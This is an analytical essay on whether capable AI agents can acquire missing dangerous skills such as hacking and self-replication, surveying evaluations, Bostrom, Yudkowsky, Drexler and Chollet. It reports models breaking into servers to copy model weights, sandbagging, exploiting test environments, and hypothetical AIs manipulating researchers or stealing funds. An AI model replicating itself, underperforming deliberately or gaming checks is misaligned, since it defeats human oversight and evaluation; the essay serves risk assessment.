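# Whether a generally capable AI agent can acquire any missing dangerous skill on demand

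## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A generally capable AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and performs well across many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't built for. Such agents have uneven abilities, so one that writes good software may still be poor at breaking into computers or running copies of itself on other machines. Skills like these are dangerous because each could by itself make large-scale harm or a loss of human control possible. Developers and government institutes therefore test for them, and a model's failure on these tests gives some reason to release it with lighter safeguards. Some writers on AI risk think this reason is weak because an agent that is good at learning, research and building tools could acquire whatever skills it lacks. Others doubt that it could.

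OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a gap of this kind. It was a strong programmer for its time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts it at even odds of completing a software task that takes a human expert about two and a quarter hours. Then Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told it to break into a weakly defended server and set up a working copy of a language model there. Leaving aside three refusals, it failed 47 times out of 47. (The model to copy was Qwen, which anyone can download. GPT-5 runs on OpenAI's machines and has no access to its own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model.)

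The 47 failures are somewhat reassuring, because the server had one easily exploited vulnerability and no defences. But zero successes in 47 attempts is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, which is roughly that rate, and at that rate a dozen independent attempts have an even chance of producing at least one success.

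The comfort was also short-lived. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its attempts in the same experiment, but GPT-5.4, which came out seven months after GPT-5, succeeded in 12 of 36. Anthropic's models went from the 2 in 36 to 29 in 36 within nine months. However, OpenAI's improvement came from training a new model, and GPT-5 itself learned nothing in that time. Evidence that a new release can do what an earlier one couldn't is much easier to find than evidence that an agent can acquire a missing skill by itself.

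Reviews of the evidence can also become outdated. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers systems up to mid-2025, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. They add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, so thin evidence may reflect limits on testing rather than a lack of ability.

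### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that a capable agent will acquire most cognitive skills, given time, feedback and resources. The strong form is that the agent can acquire any skill when it needs it, without help.

Let T be the time an agent needs to gain a skill, and D the time until it must use that skill or somebody stops it. The weak form says that T is finite for most cognitive skills if someone provides generous resources. The strong form says that T is smaller than D for every skill, using only resources the agent can get for itself. Someone who accepts the weak form can consistently treat an agent's failure on a replication test as evidence that it will remain unable to replicate for a year. If the strong form is true, that failure provides almost no such assurance, however well the testers ran the test. In Nick Bostrom's terms, the weak form concerns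 a system's indirect reach, which is what it can do after first building further abilities. The strong form treats indirect reach as nearly as good as direct reach, which is what the system can do now.

One definition of artificial general intelligence is already close to the strong form of the claim. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of learning, defines the term in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system's ability to learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. This definition covers only human skills, and it compares the system's efficiency with people's but sets no time limit.

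Because the strong form of the claim covers "any" dangerous skill, one well-established exception is enough to refute it. The skills it covers also have little in common. Proving a theorem takes text and computation, while growing a virus takes a laboratory and manual skill, so a long run of successes in mathematics is weak evidence that an agent could learn to grow a virus.

The claim also depends on what counts as "acquiring" a skill. For questions of safety, an agent that writes a program to solve mazes should count as having acquired that skill, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it and its tools achieve together. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise locates capability in systems that combine models, tools and environments. But the agent must acquire the skill itself, so a better model that OpenAI's engineers spend months building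 would not count as the agent acquiring a skill on demand.

"On demand" also implies limits on resources and time. If acquiring a skill takes more resources than the agent has, or takes so long that its operators shut it down first, the agent cannot acquire that skill in practice, even if it could in principle.

The claim is about ability, not about whether an agent would want to copy itself. Air and colleagues instructed their models to replicate and measured only whether they could. METR (2026) also focused on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it judged that lack of ability limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models more than good alignment does. It expects alignment to matter more as abilities grow.

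### What a model can learn after its training ends

A language model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start random and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully. Developers first train the network to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which includes practice on tasks and feedback from people, then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a growing share of recent progress comes from post-training.

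All this happens before release. A user's praise does not change a deployed model's weights. One reason developers freeze them is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik regard the freeze as a basic defect. They argue in a March 2026 paper, as summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, that today's systems stop learning on deployment and depend on engineers to retrain them when conditions change.

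*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Repairing a lost ability is easier to check than gaining one the model never had, so the result bears on the claim only indirectly. But it does show that keeping weights frozen is a current engineering choice.

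A model whose weights are fixed can still learn from the text in its context window, which is all it can take into account at once. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that passes it observations, carries out its commands and returns the results. The observations and results add to the text in the window as the agent works. The agent loses what it learned from that text when the window fills up or the job ends. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and treats the next one as new.

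Developers get around this by letting agents write things down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, describes an agent that can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. Agents can also load skill files, which are written instructions and scripts for a type of task. In a February 2026 benchmark reported by Jiang and colleagues, skill files curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while files the agents wrote for themselves lowered those rates by 1.3 points. The self-written files are the relevant ones for acquiring skills on demand, but the models tested were well behind GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for it.

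### Hidden skills and absent ones

A model can also fail a test because the testers did not get it to show what it could do. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it can go wrong for mundane reasons.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this weakness to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra's best score on a non-public set of games likewise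 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning. ARC Prize fairly objects that a truly general system should also manage without these changes to the harness.

Refusals also hide skills. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of its 82 runs in the replication experiment. If Air and colleagues had counted those as failures, its success rate would have been 15% instead of 33%.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on models up to October 2025, says that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough that automated monitors miss it. The institute found no unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of its own tests, though it acknowledges that its monitors might have missed some.

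Hidden skills complicate the evidence for and against the claim. If a model fails a task in March and succeeds in May, it may have learned something, or somebody may have changed a setting that exposed a skill it already had. Only the first counts as acquisition, though a regulator may not care which happened, since the danger in May is the same.

### Five routes, and what they need

An agent, or the line of models it belongs to, can come by a missing skill in five ways:

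1. **As a by-product of general training.** GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended.
2. **By learning during a task.** In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own.
3. **By building or borrowing a tool.** When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then further programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.
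4. **By training a model.** In a test called PostTrainBench, agents post-train small open models to do better at mathematics or coding, for example. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives the best agents' score in April 2026 as 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions made by human developers.
5. **By getting someone else to do the work.** In the coding tool Claude Code, one agent can direct several sub-agents with different specialisms.

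The routes do not support the claim equally. Skills that emerge as by-products of training appear when the developer trains a model, so they can explain why GPT-5.4 could do what GPT-5 could not, but they don't let a deployed agent acquire a missing skill on demand. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the replication researchers see this pattern, with success rising alongside general progress in coding and hacking. Training a model helps an agent only if it can then use that model as its own replacement or as a tool. An agent could also get the work done by other AI systems or by people it hires or deceives. A person's help strictly breaks the condition "unaided", but that would be little reassurance if the harm still occurred.

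Whatever the route, the agent needs five things to acquire a skill. First, it needs information about the task, or a way to get it by exploring. Second, it needs a feedback signal that tells better attempts from worse ones. Clark notes that writing fast low-level code for AI chips suits automated research unusually well because the results are so easy to verify. Few people would say a research idea is as easy to judge. Third, it needs computing power or equipment, which can be expensive. Astra's best run on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Fourth, it needs time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but that doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a bank's identity check. Fifth, it needs to be left alone long enough to finish. OpenAI, for example,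 runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions that automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how quickly an agent can learn when a test supplies all five things. The information is in the game, progress through the levels gives feedback, ARC Prize covers the computing bill, and nobody has a reason to intervene. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that both models scored below 1%. Astra, a later model, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels when its reasoning was retained. This strongly supports the weak form of the claim but is almost no evidence for the strong form, in which an agent has to find the five things for itself, possibly against opposition. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended and behave predictably, and it does not call Astra a general intelligence.

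### How capable agents are at the end of 2026

The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds in half of its attempts. Length here is the time a human expert takes, so the horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the agent runs. Clark puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026.

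Since then, the best agents have become too capable for METR's present tasks to measure reliably. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and cheating has made the figures less certain still. It estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted exploits of the test environment as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it trusts neither number. GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger, scoring 57.9% on a test of command-line work, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So it is reasonable to think the best agents can do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

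That applies to tidy tasks with clear success criteria. METR finds that agents do worse on messier work, and that a new contractor is a better comparison for them than an experienced employee who knows the project. Research is messier still, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested seven leading models on 36 long AI research and development tasks, concludes that current research agents are closer to engineering optimisers than to autonomous researchers. Within a bounded problem, they choose practical directions, write working solutions and improve them. The study appeared in August, a month before Astra.

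## The view that general competence supplies the missing skills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced direct and indirect reach in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compares three kinds of mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Their direct reach differs, just as a million clerks can finish a census quickly but may be no help with a proof that one person has to hold in mind all at once. Their indirect reach is the same, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, because each kind could in time lead to the others.

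Bostrom then argues that if humanity can eventually build a superintelligence, our own indirect reach is already as great as a superintelligence's. This doesn't let anyone do tomorrow what a superintelligence could do tomorrow. Bostrom says the difference is speed, because any of the three kinds of superintelligence could create the other two much faster than people could create any of them. So two systems can have equal indirect reach even if one needs a week to do what takes the other a century. Indirect reach by itself supports only the weak form of the claim, in which the time T is finite.

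### Six superpowers

In chapter 6 Bostrom asks what a superintelligence could do. Knowing that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455 would tell us little about what to expect from it, so he lists six strategically important tasks: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. A system has the corresponding "superpower" if it is far better at one of these tasks than the rest of civilisation combined.

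Intelligence amplification is special among the skills on the list because it produces more ability. Suppose a system is superb at AI research and hopeless at persuasion. It can use its research skill to gain the ability to persuade, either by building a better version of itself or by building a separate system that models people well. On this argument, a system's other weaknesses hardly matter if it is good enough at AI research. A system without that research skill could also get improved indirectly. Bostrom notes that a system with great strategic skill could arrange to be the one that human programmers choose to improve. Members of an online reading group on the book added that a system skilled at manipulation could get AI researchers to help it, and that one skilled at hacking could steal the money to pay them.

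The argument is strong for a system that meets Bostrom's definition, meaning one that already beats the whole world at AI research. Its implications are much less clear for an agent that is merely good at AI research, which is closer to what exists at the end of 2026. Such an agent would improve itself more slowly and would probably need its developer's computers to do so.

### The argument from human generality

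Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, bases his argument on humans, the only general intelligence we can observe. People have landed probes on Mars, although their ancestors were never selected for skill at orbital mechanics. People can also design hives and dams without the instincts that bees and beavers use to build them. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have brains a third the size of ours, but they do none of these things. Yudkowsky infers that humans evolved an ability much broader than the tasks evolution selected for, which he describes as the ability to learn how many different domains work and to make plans that cross them.

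His example of such a plan comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only choose legal moves. A general system with the same goal might work out that its opponent needs sleep, learn how telephones work, and call him in the middle of the night. The example also shows why people who hold this view expect an agent to acquire missing skills unprompted. Such a planner would learn how telephones work because doing so would help it win.

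Yudkowsky accepts that generality has limits. No amount of general intelligence is likely to reverse a well-designed cryptographic hash (a function that scrambles data so that nobody can practically recover the original), and programs can play noughts and crosses or Go well without being general. He sees the disagreement as being about which skills are so closely related that an AI with one can easily acquire the other, as an AI that can drive blue cars could easily learn to drive red ones. He thinks we tend to underestimate how much different skills overlap. An ancient Greek would have seen nothing in common between captaining a ship and forging a sword, because the Greek could see ships and anvils but didn't know that both jobs use the same brain circuits for planning and controlling movement.

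That is a good reason to expect more overlap between tasks than is apparent, but it doesn't establish how much more. Tasks can also look more similar than they are. Tom Reed points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law.

Critics sometimes reply that "intelligence" is just a name for a collection of separate skills. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that there are many skills but say that these overlap substantially. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it is hard to call either smarter, but the comparison is easy if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. This seems right, but a system could have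 become better at two thousand things by training on each of them separately, in which case it would need training for the next one too.

The Mars probes may not demonstrate the general competence of any individual, since thousands of people built them using several centuries of written physics. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time without farms. One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group therefore asked whether the decisive human advantage might be a narrower talent for storing and passing on knowledge. The computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in his review of the book that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared, such as from mouse-sized to elephant-sized brains, had brought no comparable gain in power.

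The natural reply is that an AI agent needn't repeat the 300,000 years, because its training data include much of what people wrote down over those centuries. I think this reply works well for skills that people have documented, such as most of software engineering, but less well for tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and seldom manage to write down.

### Universality and its price

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, argued more boldly that a mind that can model any environment is universally capable, and that human minds are already of this kind. Ruthenis likens general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property of a system that can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A system either has this property or doesn't, and quite simple systems have it. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence consists of the ability to build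 a mathematical model of any environment and a planner that can find a way to a goal in any such model.

People cope with complicated environments by using abstractions. A chess player treats a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist treats many traders as a market. If every real system has some mathematical description, then a person with pen and paper can in principle understand any of them. Ruthenis concedes that some systems may be too big for our memory or take us too long to work through, but he considers these limits quantitative rather than qualitative.

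Whether an agent can acquire a skill on demand, though, depends entirely on the limits of quantity. The gap between solving a problem in principle and solving it in practice can be very wide. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a procedure that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks each output. If any program solves the problem, the procedure will find a solution. We have therefore had a universal problem solver for over fifty years, for any task where a computer can check the answer.

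Levin's procedure is too slow to acquire hacking skills on demand. If the best program is ℓ bits long and takes t steps, the procedure may need about 2^ℓ × t steps. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps even if the program itself needs only one. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second could take 40,000 years to complete the search.

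Ruthenis doesn't claim otherwise, and says that a system may have to "grow" into its generality, as humans did over their long prehistory. The universality argument is therefore about what is possible in principle. It rules out the objection that a general mind can never acquire some skills because they are the wrong sort. It gives no value for T, and a capable agent's advantage over blind search has to come from its knowledge and its good guesses about where to look.

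A related dispute is whether generality is all-or-nothing. One reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested thinking of a geometric series, in which an agent's first round of learning gives it an amount a of new ability and each later round yields r times as much as the one before. The total is a/(1 − r), which is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1. A smooth rise in r can therefore still produce something like a threshold. If real agents behave this way, testers would see them acquire more and more skills by themselves before the sharp rise, whereas they might see very little if generality were truly binary.

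### Three perspectives on how AI gains capabilities

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes three expectations about how AI will take on a new kind of work, such as industrial design. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect human engineers to develop and adapt it. People who expect today's language models to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI) say other AIs will do this development. Byrnes thinks no such development will be necessary. He compares a future AGI to the eight billion humans, who share more or less one brain design and just figure out industrial design when they want to do it. He expects AGI to do the same.

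His second example is robotics. A person using an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot for the first time fumbles for a while but is much better within a few hours. This doesn't require a research project or breeding a new kind of human.

Byrnes sees AGI as the ability to work out things one doesn't already know. He imagines a million very fast minds, each as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, that never came across cryptocurrency in training. They may have no answer when first asked about it, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, which for them is months or years of thinking, they understand it better than any human expert. He notes that such an AI might not understand something during a safety test and then figure it out later. This is close to the strong form of the claim, with T at about one day.

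But Byrnes is describing a future kind of AI, which he guesses is 5 to 25 years away. He thinks the ability comes from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and language models lack, and that language models will never get it through more training or better scaffolding. Citing him in support of the claim that GPT-6 Astra can pick up whatever skill it needs therefore misrepresents his view.

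Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments whether Byrnes's last two perspectives differ. If AIs can do the development work, then some process produces an AI that can do the task. That process may be an algorithm that learns continually, or training in practice environments that other AIs have built. Greenblatt doesn't think this matters much so long as the process is quick and cheap, since people also have to go to school or work out how to learn something.

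Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. In his experience, when people who expect language models to become AGI are asked how an AI would learn to do this, they describe a project that no restaurant owner has ever undertaken or needed. Developers would train the AI on an enormous set of emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Such a project is often slow or expensive, and sometimes it is impossible because the data don't exist.

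Greenblatt accepted that there was a difference but expected it to have little effect on the overall pace of progress. He thought an AGI probably wouldn't need the simulated restaurant, since the task is easy enough. On hard tasks, he argued, people would also benefit from building training material for themselves, particularly if one person could learn a skill and pass it to everyone else, as copies of an AI can. Byrnes agreed that if the development work were always possible, and as quick and cheap as human learning, its exact nature wouldn't matter much for how fast AI takes off.

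So the two end up closer than they began, and their remaining disagreement is about the resources needed to acquire a skill. I think the difference matters more than Greenblatt allows when an agent is acting without its developer's help. An agent that learns as it goes needs the task and some time, while one that has to train a model needs data, a lot of computing power and somewhere to run the result, each of which gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse.

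### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the full argument for the strong form step by step. Put together from their separate arguments, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Very different skills, including the dangerous ones, depend largely on the same underlying abilities to learn, model and plan.
2. A generally capable agent has these abilities to a high degree.
3. An agent that has them can turn them into any particular skill, either directly or by first improving itself.
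4. It can get the information, feedback, computing power and equipment for this by its own efforts.
5. It can finish before it needs the skill or before somebody stops it.

The weak form of the claim follows from premises 1 to 3. The strong form requires all five premises to hold for every dangerous skill.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees gives good support to the common core in premise 1. Test scores add a little support. The psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' marks in French and in English, which means that one mark accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other. Yudkowsky himself puts little weight on such figures, because they concern differences between people, while he wants to explain why humans as a species can do so much more than other animals. A program that plays superhuman Go and nothing else shows that a skill can exist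 without the core, which is consistent with the core also being able to produce that skill. I would accept the premise for most intellectual work, but I find it less convincing for skills that are partly manual.

It is harder to say whether today's agents have enough of these abilities. Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models had a vast store of ready-made methods but could not invent new ones, so an apparently new game might just be a blend of games they had already seen. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot invent methods, though those games are small and regular.

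Even if there is a simple core, it may not arrive all at once. Greenblatt points out that the essentials of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, yet took many years of research to develop. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method probably consists of several innovations, perhaps twenty. An AI with half of them would then be partly general. Byrnes replied that such an AI might do nothing that language models can't already do until the work was almost finished. If he is right, an AI's failures on tests would be poor evidence about what later versions could do.

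In his essay, Reed mainly disputes premise 3, particularly Bostrom's route through AI research. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the internet has descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Training on such material is like trying to learn chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Programming is the major exception, because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For other tasks, he says, more efficient learning won't help because the data to learn from don't exist.

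Reed also doesn't think that simulations can fill the gap. AI systems doing research inside a data centre would have to judge their progress by tests, which are imperfect stand-ins for real-world performance. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Such a system would struggle to check that its successor had become better at winning elections, because in markets and politics the relevant information doesn't exist until people react to what somebody does. Reed compares this to playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and it is usually useless after five minutes of play against real opponents.

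One could object that the agent doesn't need all these skills in advance, because a superb learner could pick up the rest once it is out in the world. Reed doubts that AI researchers could design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to try it on, which evolution had. This seems to me the weakest part of his essay. Evolution's problems were wide-ranging, but they didn't include calculus or spacecraft. If a learner shaped by life on the savannah could go on to do physics, then one trained on thousands of programming, mathematical and scientific tasks might also go far beyond those tasks.

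Reed's argument also gives less reassurance about computer security than about political manipulation or running an army, because the exception he makes for programming covers much of what hacking and replication involve. An agent can practise these skills on machines it controls and get a reliable signal each time, by checking whether an exploit opened the server or a copied model responds.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised similar doubts in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate with Greenblatt about whether human-level AI would soon build something far more capable than itself. Patel had long thought that a shortage of computing power would slow the process, as would a shortage of data from human experts, which he believes is behind most recent progress. Greenblatt thinks that human-level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032. Both limits are as much about premise 4 as premise 3,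 because they concern what the agent has to obtain from outside. Premise 4 also has the least support from the writers in this section. The argument from human generality assumes a learner who is free to read, experiment and ask for help, and a deployed agent may have none of these freedoms.

Premise 5 depends on how much of the learning is thinking. Byrnes assumes that an AGI could learn at least 100 times as fast as people do. At that rate, three years of study would take about eleven days. But if the skill also requires six months of waiting for other people to respond or for cells to grow, learning it would still take more than six months. The premise is therefore most plausible for skills that an agent can practise entirely on a computer, and even for those it may fail if the operators act within hours.

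### Several meanings of "intelligence"

Some critics think the case looks stronger than it is because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in more than one sense. He defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. When he discusses an AI's goals, he uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In his account of how quickly AI might improve, intelligence is a quantity whose rate of growth equals the effort and skill that go into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance").

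A system could become a much better planner without learning anything about virology, so raising its general competence would not automatically make it better in every domain. Bostrom writes equations for intelligence as though it were a single number, and Davis argued in his review that the expected quick passage from human to superhuman level depends heavily on this simplification. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, separates learning from competence altogether.

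The best reply is that the argument doesn't need to treat intelligence as a single quantity, and Bostrom's remark about an IQ of 6,455 suggests that he would agree. His superpowers are tasks, so one can argue instead that a system good enough at AI research can build systems that are good at hacking, persuasion, designing new technologies and so on. This version replaces one sweeping claim with several separate ones, each of which might be false. For example, skill at AI research could be enough to produce an expert hacker but not an expert virologist.

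## The view that learning is separate from doing and skills are built one at a time

If AI research produces an expert hacker, it matters which system gains the skill. Bostrom moves quickly from a system that is good at AI research to one that is good at everything else. Drexler (2019) replies in *Reframing Superintelligence* that these are normally separate, with one process doing the learning and another piece of software doing the work. A company can therefore gain a hacking skill without changing any agent it has already released.

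Drexler starts from two ways we use the word "intelligent". We call a child intelligent if she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and we call an expert intelligent because of what he can do, regardless of how fast he is still learning. If an illness stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise his intelligence in the problems he solved. People seldom need to distinguish learning from doing because the two usually happen together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them.

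A person learns from her own experiences, one at a time, and has to teach other people what she knows. A developer can instead pool the records of thousands of running copies of an AI system, train a new version on all of them, test it, and send it to every user as a download, so the copies don't have to learn while they work. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers use a reward signal to shape a system's behaviour, but the finished system runs without one.

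A system also doesn't need to modify itself for a new capability to appear. Drexler points out that developing a capability means building something that has it, and the builder can stay the same. He divides AI research into loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips and writing benchmarks, none of which requires general intelligence. He thinks that automating these jobs could lead to extremely fast progress, perhaps even an intelligence explosion, without a central self-improving agent. So he isn't sceptical that dangerous skills could arrive soon, but he disagrees with Bostrom about which systems will have them.

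The replication results fit Drexler's model well, since GPT-5 never improved and OpenAI's training process produced a successor that could do the task. But Drexler says his model is partly a description and partly a recommendation, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the description. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Shah's objection that a trained system with an external memory may be able to learn and plan while in use. Today's agents have such memories in the form of notes and skill files, so Drexler's term "fixed software" describes a model's weights well but the agent built around them less well.

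### The cost of one more skill

Drexler expected largely distinct systems to do hacking, translation, theorem proving and aircraft design. If every skill needs its own system, an agent that lacks a skill is far from acquiring it.

Language models have made this view less plausible. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written four years after Drexler's report on "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), criticises the picture of developers training a new model from scratch for each task. Developers can instead train one foundation model on very broad data and then adapt it to each task with a small amount of extra computing.

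The savings in compute can be very large. Suppose that training a capable model takes 10^25 calculations and that adapting it to a new task takes a ten-thousandth of that, or 10^21. A thousand models trained from scratch would need 10^28 calculations. One foundation model with a thousand adaptations would need 10^25 + 1,000 × 10^21, which is 1.1 × 10^25, or about 900 times less. The ten-thousandth is an illustrative assumption, and the true fraction depends on how close the new task is to the original training. With numbers like these, a model could still acquire skills one at a time, but each new skill would take little additional compute.

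Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and accepted much of this. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. However, he thought language models strengthened his distinction between learning and doing, because they learn an enormous amount from text without acting in the world. In the later, shorter *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes AI as a pool of resources that people can combine and sees no sign of it merging into a single entity.

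### Efficiency in gaining skills

If learning and doing are different, a test of what a system can do doesn't measure how well it learns. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the first ARC test, bases his definition of intelligence on this distinction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence. With unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can score very well on one task and be almost useless on the next.

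*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) puts the measure into words as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed. Chollet's full formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version is:

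efficiency = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of the solution a learner still has to work out after finding the shortest program that handles its practice examples. If the test repeats the practice examples, the difficulty is zero, so a system gets no credit for memorising the answers.

Suppose two agents each break into 80% of the machines in a hacking test, and the test has a difficulty of 0.6, based on how much its machines differ from those in training. Agent A started with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed 0.2 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Agent B started with 0.5 and needed 1.0, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. A is five times as efficient a learner, despite having the same test score. If both agents also fail a replication test, A's failure is less reassuring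 because A would probably need less experience to learn the skill.

Philosophers may dispute whether efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. The more practical difficulty is that Chollet measures efficiency by how much experience a learner needs, while the strong form of the claim is about how much time it needs.

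An agent that learns inefficiently can still learn quickly. Suppose a person needs 100 hours of practice to learn some hacking technique and an agent needs 10,000. If a thousand copies of the agent practise at once, each ten times as fast as a person, they finish in one hour. Something then has to combine what the copies learned, which is the sort of pooling Drexler describes. Using many copies helps only when they can all practise at once, so it wouldn't help an agent learn to run one particular restaurant.

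### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think mathematics rules out a general learner. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task conflicts with the "no free lunch" theorem (David Wolpert and William Macready, 1997).

The theorem concerns search. Let X be a finite set of possible solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that gives every solution in X a score in Y. An algorithm tries solutions one after another, never the same one twice, and chooses each new one in the light of the scores so far. Let d be any sequence of m scores. Then for any two algorithms a and b:

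Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f from X to Y. In other words, if we give all problems equal weight, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given run of scores. A brilliant search method does no better on average than blind guessing.

Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples, and a small case shows why it holds. Suppose a rule labels each of three objects either 0 or 1, and we have seen that the first two are 1. Two of the eight possible rules fit what we saw, one giving the third object a 1 and the other a 0. A learner that expects the pattern to continue and a learner that expects it to break are each right about one of these two rules.

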